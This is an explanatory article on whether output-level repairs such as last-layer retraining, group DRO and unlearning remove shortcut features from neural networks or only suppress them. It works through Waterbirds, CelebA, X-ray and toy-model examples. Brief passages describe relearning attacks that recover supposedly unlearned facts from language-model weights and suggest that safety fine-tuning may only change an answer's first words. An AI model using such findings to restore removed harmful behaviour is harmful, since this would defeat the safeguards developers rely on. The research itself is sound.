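# Does a fix at the output layer remove a learned shortcut or only hide it?

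## What is a learned shortcut, and what could it mean to remove one?

A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that works on the training data by using a cue irrelevant to the task. For example, an image classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Many repairs take little compute because they change the model only near its output. It is unclear whether such a repair removes the rule or leaves it in the model unused, where a little more training could bring it back. The question is harder to answer because researchers mean different things by "removed".

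Shortcuts are hard to notice because developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so a cue that predicts the answer in one also predicts it in the other. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, so training could not have singled out shape as the intended rule. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models also rely on shortcuts, in their case links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area.

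### Birds on water, and X-rays from two hospitals

Much of the research uses an artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature, the one the label describes, while the background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but has no bearing on what the label means.

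The combinations of bird type and background form four groups. The training counts below come from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), and the test counts come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
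| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The test images are balanced data, meaning that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Half the birds of each kind have water behind them and half have land.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on this set in the usual way, to make as few errors as possible on average. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups fares worst, was 60.0%. The average is so high because they weight each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that set, so getting four in ten of them wrong would lower the average by less than half a percentage point. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the network is trained. The same kind of network scores 6.7% on its worst group if training stops after one pass through the images, and Izmailov and colleagues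 get 68.9% with their own settings, so any claimed improvement needs to be compared with a baseline trained with the same settings.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick case above a random healthy one (random guessing gives 0.5). A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave 0.861 on the pooled images, and a separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of those images.

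The scores within each hospital are perhaps more informative, because knowing the hospital is no help there. The jointly trained network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the National Institutes of Health, so without the hospital cue it did about as well on images from the hospitals it was trained on as on those from Indiana. Zech and colleagues also varied the cue deliberately. When they drew training sets with a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, performance on the pooled images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. With equal rates there was no such gain. They caution that other differences between the hospitals may also have played a part.

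### Encoder, head and probe

An image classifier of this type has two parts. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns an input into a list of numbers called the representation. The head, usually a single linear layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get an answer. Developers usually pretrain the encoder on a large general collection of images, then continue training it on the smaller dataset they care about, which is called fine-tuning.

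Researchers find out what a representation contains by training a small classifier, called a probe, on it while the encoder stays frozen. A background probe, for example, learns to predict "land" or "water" from the numbers that a bird classifier computes. Accuracy depends on the probe as well as the representation, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a standing disagreement over how powerful the probe should be. Some researchers want the simplest possible probe, so that any success is due to the representation, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates what the representation contains. A common check is to run the same probe on an encoder with random weights.

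The fixes discussed here act "at the output" in different senses. Last-layer retraining keeps the encoder and fits a new head on balanced data. Concept erasure edits the representation that feeds the head, so that a chosen class of probes can no longer predict the concept from it. Safety fine-tuning, which trains a language model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave acceptably, can change weights at any depth. Here "output" refers to a position in the text, because the suspicion is that this training mainly changes the first few words of an answer.

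### Four senses of "removed"

Most users care about whether a model relies on the shortcut. A model relies on the background if its answers change when the background changes and the bird stays the same. Worst-group accuracy is the usual but imperfect proxy for reliance, because it needs examples in which the cue and the label disagree. Izmailov and colleagues describe a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, which networks use as a shortcut. As far as the researchers know, the set has no healthy patients with a drain, so one of the two groups that could expose the shortcut is empty.

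A model can stop relying on a feature that remains available, meaning that a probe can still read it from the representation. Suppressing the feature at the output therefore doesn't show that it is gone from the representation. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this in a network that compresses sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, which is small enough to track each feature's contribution. The network was trained to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while the encoder stayed frozen. The B output's AUC for detecting B fell from 0.853 to 0.504, but restoring only the bias added to that output brought it back to 0.820. When the encoder was also trained, at the same rate as the rest of the network, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501), and a linear probe of the four numbers scored 0.511, against 0.867 with the encoder frozen. Even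 then, more flexible predictors detected traces of B.

That experiment also measured a recovery cost, a single number for how much data or training it takes to bring the old behaviour back. For larger models, researchers usually run a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the repaired model on a few examples and measure how fast the old behaviour returns. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, took image classifiers that had apparently forgotten one class, fine-tuned them on a small part of that class, and counted the passes through the data until accuracy on that class was back at 90%. Such a count means little by itself, because a model never trained on the class would also learn it at some speed.

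This is why the most demanding sense brings in a reference model, a comparable model that never learned the shortcut, class or fact in question. The sharpest version comes from research on unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for exactly that. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Training involves chance, so each dataset yields a distribution of possible models. An unlearning method succeeds if

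distance(models after unlearning F, models trained from scratch on D without F) ≤ τ

for some chosen measure of distance and tolerance τ. A model that refuses every question about F can fail this test, because a model that never saw F might still answer some of them partly right. Yong and colleagues trained ten reference models from different random starts, so as not to mistake ordinary variation for leftover knowledge.

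Comparing a model with a reference model still leaves some questions open. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him. The comparison also depends on whether "never" covers pretraining. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, started from a pretrained network and retrained it without one class, bird, which it then recognised 0% of the time. When they amplified bird features from the original model and copied them into the retrained model's middle layers, accuracy rose to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They attribute this to features left over from pretraining. Whatever the cause, the retrained model had not seen the bird pictures in its final training, so recovery alone cannot show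 that those pictures had left a trace.

Shortcuts fit the scheme awkwardly because there is no F to delete. The shortcut in Waterbirds comes from how often each type of bird appears with each background, not from any particular image. Cutting every group down to the size of the smallest would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images, and the lack of data alone would change a model trained on them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made a better comparison by rebuilding the dataset with different pairings of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the background carried no information about the bird, 73.8% when the two matched in the usual 95% of images, and 38.4% when they always matched. The 91.9% is a reasonable reference for judging a repair to a model trained on the usual pairing.

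### What arrives with the input and what sits in the weights

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, distinguish a network's weights, which represent its training data, from its activations, which represent the current input. An image's background is part of the input, so it will tend to be represented in the activations unless training leads the encoder to discard it. Izmailov and colleagues fitted background probes to many networks before and after training on Waterbirds, and found no consistent change in how well the probes did. Reading the background from a representation therefore shows only that the information is available, and even an encoder never trained on Waterbirds may provide it. Training on Waterbirds adds the link from water to the answer "waterbird", which is stored in the weights.

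Facts are different from shortcuts. A person's date of birth is not in the question "When was she born?", so a model that reliably gets it right must have it in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test on this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* An attacker fine-tunes a language model on some of the facts it should have lost, then tries to get out other facts that nobody could guess from the first batch. For information learned in pretraining, the attack recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The weights are the only plausible source of those answers.

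We can run the same kind of test on a repaired bird classifier by fine-tuning it on a few pictures in which only waterbirds appear on water. The shortcut will return, but this is much weaker evidence that the repair only hid it, because the pictures supply both the water and its link to waterbirds. Habits, such as complying with a harmful request, fall awkwardly between facts and shortcuts. They are stored in the weights, as facts are, but a few examples may be enough to teach a habit to a model that never had it.

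### A model with two numbers

A toy example makes these distinctions precise enough to calculate with. Let c be the type of bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and b the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). For each variable, the two values are equally common. The encoder turns a picture into the representation (c, 2b), so the background signal is twice as large as the bird signal. A head with weights (w₁, w₂) computes the score w₁c + 2w₂b and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive.

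Suppose that b always equals c in training. Then there are only two distinct training points, (1, 2) for waterbirds and (−1, −2) for landbirds. Any head with w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 gets both right, including (1, 0), which looks only at the bird. A common idealisation of training is that it picks the maximum-margin head, the one whose dividing line stays as far as possible from the nearest training point. Here that line runs at right angles to the line joining the two points, so the head is proportional to (1, 2). Its margin is √5, about 2.24, against 1 for the bird-only head. With weights (1, 2) the score is

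1 · c + 2 · 2b = c + 4b.

The background counts four times as much as the bird because the encoder doubles its weight and the head doubles it again. When b = c, the score is 5c and the answer is right. When b = −c, the score is −3c and the answer is always wrong, so worst-group accuracy is zero and accuracy on balanced data is 50%. The answer depends entirely on the background, since changing b moves the score by 8 and always flips the answer. Yet both features are available, since a probe with weights (1, 0) recovers the bird without error and one with weights (0, 1) recovers the background.

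Real networks can behave much like the toy model. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its score for the bird alone and its score for the background alone, which is the form of c + 4b. They also trained networks on pictures that join an easy handwritten digit to a harder image, such as a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, as in the toy model. On Waterbirds, it was 38.4% when bird and background agreed perfectly in training, so the bird still swayed some of the answers, which it never does in the toy model.

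## What does retraining the last layer change, and what does it leave in place?

In a bird classifier with the representation (c, 2b) and the head (1, 2), the first number is the type of bird, so the representation already contains what the classifier needs and only the head's weights are wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the same is true of many real networks with shortcuts. Their repair, Deep Feature Reweighting, replaces the head and leaves the encoder unchanged.

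### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data, shortcut included.
2. Discard the head. Run held-out examples through the frozen encoder, save their representations, and rescale each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every example from the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others.
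4. Fit a new head to these examples by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, step 4 looks for the weights w and offset a that minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + a))) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

where zᵢ is the representation of example i and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The first term is small when the head gives confident right answers. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for every non-zero weight and so pushes the weights of unhelpful numbers to exactly zero. On Waterbirds the encoder outputs 2,048 numbers and the balanced set has only about 500 images, so very many heads would fit it perfectly. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy there was 87.7%, against 92.9% with it.

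The examples also need to be new to the encoder. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on examples from the training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The encoder has already fitted the few exceptions in its training set, so their representations no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group.

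The results on four standard datasets are below. The mean weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before → after | Mean, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence contradict another, follow from it, or neither? | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
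| CivilComments: is a comment toxic? | Mention of a group, such as women or Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Mean accuracy falls on every dataset because the shortcut usually gives the right answer on data that look like the training set. The gains are much larger for images than for text. Retraining the last layer still roughly matches a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels, and it takes far less computing. Once the representations are saved, training a new head on 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

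### The bird was there before the repair

A new head can only help if the encoder captures features more useful than the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, without retraining anything. For a network trained on the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For one trained on images where bird and background always matched, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the shortcut had only slightly reduced the other two networks' ability to tell birds apart.

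The two-number model behaves the same way. Its score is c + 4b. Without a background, b is 0 and the score is just c. The old head then classifies every bird correctly, because the background no longer outweighs the bird.

The same thing happens when the task is reversed. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the full images and 93.1% with the birds removed. In each task, the networks learned both features but gave too much weight to the one that was irrelevant to the label. The background is therefore not inherently a shortcut, and networks don't always rely more on it than on the bird.

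It is less clear where the encoders learned to recognise birds. All of them were pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. A new head on an ImageNet encoder that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst group, close to the full method's 92.9%. Without pretraining, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn to recognise birds from scratch. So on Waterbirds, much of what the new head uses may come from pretraining. On CelebA, which is far larger, the full method reached 85.0% without pretraining, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%. There, training on biased data did teach the encoder most of what the new head needed.

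Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups, which contradict the shortcut, from the encoder's training data and used them only to fit the new last layer. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

### The new head in the two-number model

On balanced data the two-number model has four distinct points. Waterbirds sit at (1, 2) and (1, −2), landbirds at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The maximum-margin head has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every waterbird a score of at least 1 and every landbird a score of at most −1. For the waterbirds this means

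w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0). The landbirds give the same conditions. The new score is c, which is right for all four groups and doesn't change with the background.

Last-layer retraining does not change the encoder, so the representation stays the same, and a background probe does exactly as well after retraining as before. A high probe score after retraining is therefore no evidence that the repair has failed, and no probe of the representation can distinguish a repaired network from an unrepaired one.

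The difference appears one step later, in the score. The old head produced scores of −5, −3, 3 and 5, whose sign always indicated the background. The new head produces only 1 and −1, which carry no information about the background.

The repair lasts only while the new head is in place. If someone fits another head to pictures in which b always equals c, the conditions reduce to w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1, so the best head is again proportional to (1, 2) and the background determines every answer.

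### Why balanced data make the difference

In real networks, too, the result depends on the data used to refit the last layer. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examines why retraining the last layer reportedly helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Its measurements did not support the first explanation it considered, which was that training squeezes each class's representations around an average dominated by the majority groups, while held-out examples stay spread out and allow a fairer dividing line. The representations had not collapsed this way even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and a group's margin was a poor guide to its accuracy.

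They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the new head. Retraining the head clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. For a given ratio, a network with a refitted head scored much like a network trained at that ratio throughout (correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments). The gains that earlier work seemed to get without balancing came mostly from hidden balancing, such as held-out sets that happened to be more even or extra weight on examples the first network got wrong.

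This is good evidence that refitting the last layer on biased data brings the shortcut back, or introduces it in networks trained on equal groups from the start.

The two-number model doesn't explain why networks trained on Waterbirds still rely on the background. In that model, adding a single waterbird on land to the biased training set makes both conditions apply, so the maximum-margin head is (1, 0). Waterbirds has 240 images that break the pattern. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a model that has a core feature, a spurious feature on a larger scale, and many numbers that are pure noise. With enough noise numbers, the head can classify most examples by the spurious feature and fit the exceptions by their particular noise values, which don't help it classify new exceptions.

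The scale matters because of what a maximum-margin head minimises. Holstege and colleagues rewrite the sum of squared weights as

v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …,

where λₖ is the variance of the representation in direction k and vₖ is how strongly that direction affects the score. Influence is therefore cheap in directions where the representation varies a lot. In the two-number model with balanced data, the variance is 4 for the background and 1 for the bird, so the same influence costs a quarter as much through the background.

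Whitening removes this discount by transforming the representation so that every direction has variance 1. It raised the worst-group accuracy of heads fitted to the biased Waterbirds data by 13.5 percentage points, without using background labels. It also improved Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Whitening can't help when bird and background always match, because the two-number representation then varies along a single line and the best head is still (1, 2).

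### If the fault is in the weights, is there anything to remove?

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the fault usually lies in how much weight the last layer gives each feature, and that the features themselves are good enough. On this view, a network's ability to detect water is not a defect, so a developer who wants reliable answers about birds has no reason to remove that information from the representation.

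The repaired network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 92.9%, slightly above the reference model's 91.9%, so by this measure the repair is as good as never having learned the shortcut.

Comparing accuracy for the same type of bird on different backgrounds tests reliance on the background more directly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the last-layer retraining and reported accuracy for every group. Before retraining, their network recognised 96.5% of waterbirds on water and 72.9% on land, a gap of 23.7 points. Retraining reduced that gap to 2.5 points and the gap for landbirds from 13.1 points to 4.2. So the background affects far fewer answers after retraining, but it still affects some.

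The change was smaller on ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ImageNet encoder, fitted heads for nine broad classes that could be told apart by their objects, and swapped the backgrounds of the test images. A head fitted to normal photographs gave the same answer after the swap 87.5% of the time, and one fitted to images with randomly mixed objects and backgrounds did so 92.4% of the time. When the object and background came from different classes, the share of answers that named the background's class fell only from 14.8% with the first head to 11.2% with the second.

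### Neurons that respond to both cues

In the two-number model, each number represents one feature, so the head can ignore the background without losing information about the bird. Real representations don't separate features as cleanly. Le and colleagues studied this using photographs of skin lesions, which a network had to classify as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin next to the lesion, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant images in the validation and test sets to create the missing group.

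| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The group that had done worst, malignant lesions without a patch, gained 21 points. Benign lesions without a patch lost almost 17 and became the worst group. A change of threshold probably explains part of this. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one and the balanced set had equal numbers, so the new head should classify more lesions as malignant whether or not it still uses patches.

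The head still seems to use the patches after the repair. If it didn't, it should be about equally accurate with and without them, provided the lesions are equally difficult. But accuracy is higher with a patch, by 13 points on malignant lesions and 18 points on benign ones. This may be because the head learned to tell pasted patches from photographed ones, which would be a new shortcut created by the balanced data.

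Le and colleagues then examined individual neurons, the units that each produce one number of the representation. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of them on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Using maps of where in an image each neuron is most active, they found that some discarded neurons responded to patches or image edges, and that some neurons with large weights responded only to the lesion. The head also kept neurons that responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. The researchers caution that these maps may not be accurate enough for this purpose, and that the findings may not carry over to other datasets.

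They later measured this in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025). Each neuron's spurious score is the share of its most active image area that falls on the patch or background. For one network, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on skin images from 37% to 71%, but the average spurious score of the neurons still in use fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 46% to 82% and the score fell from 0.45 to 0.42. Vision transformers, which have a different architecture, showed the same pattern. Switching off the neurons with the highest scores, without retraining the last layer, raised accuracy on the worst skin group by only three points. Le and colleagues conclude that the retrained layer recombines the features without eliminating the spurious ones.

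That conclusion is right about the representation, but it doesn't settle whether the answers still depend on the patch. Suppose an encoder outputs (c + b, b) instead of (c, 2b). Both numbers now respond to the background, and the first also responds to the bird. On balanced data the maximum-margin head is (1, −1), and its score is

(c + b) − b = c.

The head uses two neurons that respond to the background, and their background contributions cancel out. An average spurious score doesn't reflect this because it ignores the size and sign of the weights. Mixing does harm when the head can't use other neurons to subtract the background. If the encoder output only c + b, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water would both score 0, and no choice of weight could tell them apart.

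Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the effect on the output itself. They used Dominoes images, which put a simple handwritten digit (the spurious feature) above a photograph of an object (the core feature). They swapped one half at a time for the matching half of another image and recorded how far the output moved. The core share is the average of

core effect / (core effect + spurious effect).

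In the two-number model, flipping the bird moves the old score by 2 and flipping the background moves it by 8, so the core share is 20%. With the head (1, 0), the core share is 100%. In the real networks, it was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after Deep Feature Reweighting. A reference model trained on digits that carried no information about the object reached 95.6%. By this measure, the new head closed less than half of the gap between ordinary training and the reference model.

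The two researchers trace most of the shortfall to an averaging step near the end of many image networks. The earlier layers produce grids with one value for each position in the image, and this step averages each grid into a single number. Individual positions mostly responded either to the digit or to the object, but averaging mixed the two. The researchers replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of positions and trained it together with the new head on balanced data, keeping all the earlier layers frozen. The core share rose to 95.2%, almost the same as in the reference model.

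They also fitted the same module on the same frozen layers to predict the digit, and the core share fell to 6.1%. The digit was therefore still fully available to any later part of the network trained to predict it.

Accuracy reflects these differences only slightly. On Dominoes, accuracy on images that break the pattern was 75.6% with a new head alone and 79.0% with the learned weighting, although the core share rose by nearly 14 points. Across six datasets, the learned weighting improved accuracy over a new head by 1.2 to 4.0 points. It gave essentially no improvement on coloured digits, where the colour and the shape occupy the same positions and no weighting of positions can separate them.

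### When the encoder lacks the core feature

A new head can't use a feature that the encoder never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for such cases with their own Dominoes images, which pair an easy digit with a harder picture. Even when the digit always matched the label in training, a new head fitted to balanced data did well if the harder picture was a handwritten 7 or 9, or a coat or a dress, but not if it was a car or a truck. When 1% of the training images had a digit that didn't match the label, the new head could recover the core feature in all three versions.

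A useful control was an encoder trained only on the top halves of the images. It never saw the harder pictures during training, but a new head on it still told 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1%, and cars from trucks with 61.4%. When the digit always matched the label, an encoder trained on the full images clearly beat this control on the 7s and 9s, at about 99%, but did no better on clothes and vehicles. A new head's success therefore doesn't always mean that the network had learned the core feature without using it, since features learned for one task can happen to work for another.

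Retraining the last layer only partly corrects image networks' tendency to classify by texture. Researchers measure this tendency with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape. A standard ImageNet network had a shape bias of 21.4%. Fitting a new head on stylised images, in which the original textures no longer help, raised it to 34.0% but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. A whole network trained from scratch on the stylised images reached a shape bias of 81.4%. The standard encoder evidently supplies some information about shape, but reweighting its features produces far less shape bias than training the encoder on stylised images.

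There may also be too little balanced data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the smallest group determines the size of the balanced set. If that group has 5 images and there are four groups, the new head has only 20 images to learn from, and they may not be typical of their groups. Deep Feature Reweighting also requires someone to label the groups, which means knowing what the shortcut is. If a group is empty, as with malignant lesions next to a patch, the method can't be applied until someone finds or makes the missing examples.

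## Does retraining the whole network remove more?

A new head can only reweight the features it receives. Training every layer against the shortcut could also change those features, so that the encoder learns more about the bird and discards the background. But much of the benefit seems to come from better weighting of features that ordinary training also provides. Some repairs that retrain every layer still leave the network relying on the shortcut.

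### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the best-known method of this kind. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed for large networks, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

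max over groups g of [ (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + C/√n_g ],

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g and ℓ is the loss on one example. The term C/√n_g gives priority to small groups, whose training loss is a poorer guide to performance on new examples. The developer chooses C, and C = 0 gives the basic method. As Delzer and Bender point out, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which Deep Feature Reweighting does not.

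A large network can satisfy this objective by memorising the training set. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the worst group no longer stands out. On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues got much better results by keeping the network from fitting every example, either by stopping early or by penalising large weights far more than usual. With the stronger penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 37.8% and 21.3% for ordinary training. When the network can't fit every example, ordinary training fits the rare groups poorly. On Waterbirds, it got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

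### Giving both networks a new head

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO produces a better encoder. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO with early stopping. They then replaced both heads with new ones fitted to the same balanced data. With the new heads, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the group DRO network scored 90%.

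Group DRO's advantage of almost 22 points disappeared when both its encoder and the ordinary one were given new heads. If group DRO's encoder captured more information about birds, a new head should have done better on it than on the ordinary encoder. Refitting the head also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their original heads already weighted the features almost as well as possible. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mostly by learning a better last layer.

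The results on four other datasets are similar. In FMOW, the network sorts satellite images by land use, and the groups are regions of the world.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, before → after new head | Group DRO, before → after new head |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.0% → 89.4% | 90.6% → 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% → 41.6% | 33.1% → 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% → 72.6% | 73.5% → 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% → 78.8% | 80.4% → 77.3% |

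The new head helps both networks on FMOW because the held-out images, like the test images, are more recent than the training images. On CivilComments, group DRO with its own head does slightly better than any refitted network, so a new head doesn't always match training the whole network.

Waterbirds is a poor dataset for detecting improvements in the encoder. One large network, pretrained on a collection that includes many of the same bird types, scored 94% with a new head before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. The results on CelebA and FMOW are more informative because training on those datasets improved the encoders.

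Group DRO's advantage also fades if training continues too long. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell to 68.5% without early stopping, but training a new output layer brought it back to 88.2%. The extra training had mostly harmed how the output layer weighted the features, which still contained the information needed to classify the bird.

The comparison has a gap, which the two-number model makes visible. Suppose that training the whole network changes the encoder's output from (c, 2b) to (c, 0.1b) and leaves the head at (1, 2). The score is now

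1 · c + 2 · 0.1b = c + 0.2b,

which always has the right sign. The repair took place entirely in the encoder, yet a new head fitted to balanced data would do equally well on either encoder. So the experiment is good evidence that group DRO doesn't improve the representation of the bird, but it can't tell whether group DRO weakens the representation of the background.

### How readable is the spurious feature?

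Izmailov and colleagues measured what an encoder retains about the spurious feature by fitting the new head to predict that feature instead of the label, a method they call s-DFR. On Waterbirds, s-DFR recovered the background with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% after ordinary training. Training had no consistent effect on this score on Waterbirds or FMOW, but on CelebA it made gender harder to recover in many networks.

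Training had the opposite effect on MultiNLI. The table shows worst-group accuracy for new heads on four language models, before and after ordinary training on the task.

| Model | Predicting whether there is a negation word | Predicting the relation between the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 69.9% → 83.6% | 37.4% → 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 57.6% → 81.0% | 34.4% → 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 77.0% → 80.0% | 58.5% → 82.3% |
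| DeBERTa-Large | 66.4% → 68.3% | 61.8% → 84.8% |

Both features became easier to read in all four models. A stronger penalty on large weights made the results worse for BERT-Base. At one setting, accuracy rose to 94.4% for negation words and fell to 66.0% for the relation between the sentences. Training all the layers therefore doesn't reliably remove a spurious feature from the representation, and can make it easier to read.

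These scores come from ordinarily trained networks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) provides some weaker evidence about group DRO by comparing heat maps of the image regions that most affect the answer. The ordinary network's maps spread over the whole picture, including the background, while the group DRO network's maps concentrate on parts of the bird. But such maps depend on the head as well as the encoder, so a better head alone could produce the same change.

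### When do two networks use the same mechanism?

Another approach is to compare how the original and repaired networks respond to altered inputs. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define an intervention as a change to only one attribute of the input, such as the background. A network is invariant to an intervention if the change doesn't increase its loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

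Despite its name, this definition concerns only inputs and outputs, so it covers a model's reliance on a feature but not the feature's availability. In the two-number model, replacing the head (1, 2) with (1, 0) makes the answers invariant to the background. The original and modified models are therefore mechanistically dissimilar, even though they share an encoder.

Lubana and colleagues link this definition to the geometry of the weights. Take two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ that both do well on the same data, and move in a straight line from one to the other:

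(1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t going from 0 to 1.

A path between two networks has a barrier if the loss at some point on it rises above the straight line between the losses at its two ends. They conjecture that if a barrier remains even after matching up the two networks' neurons, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

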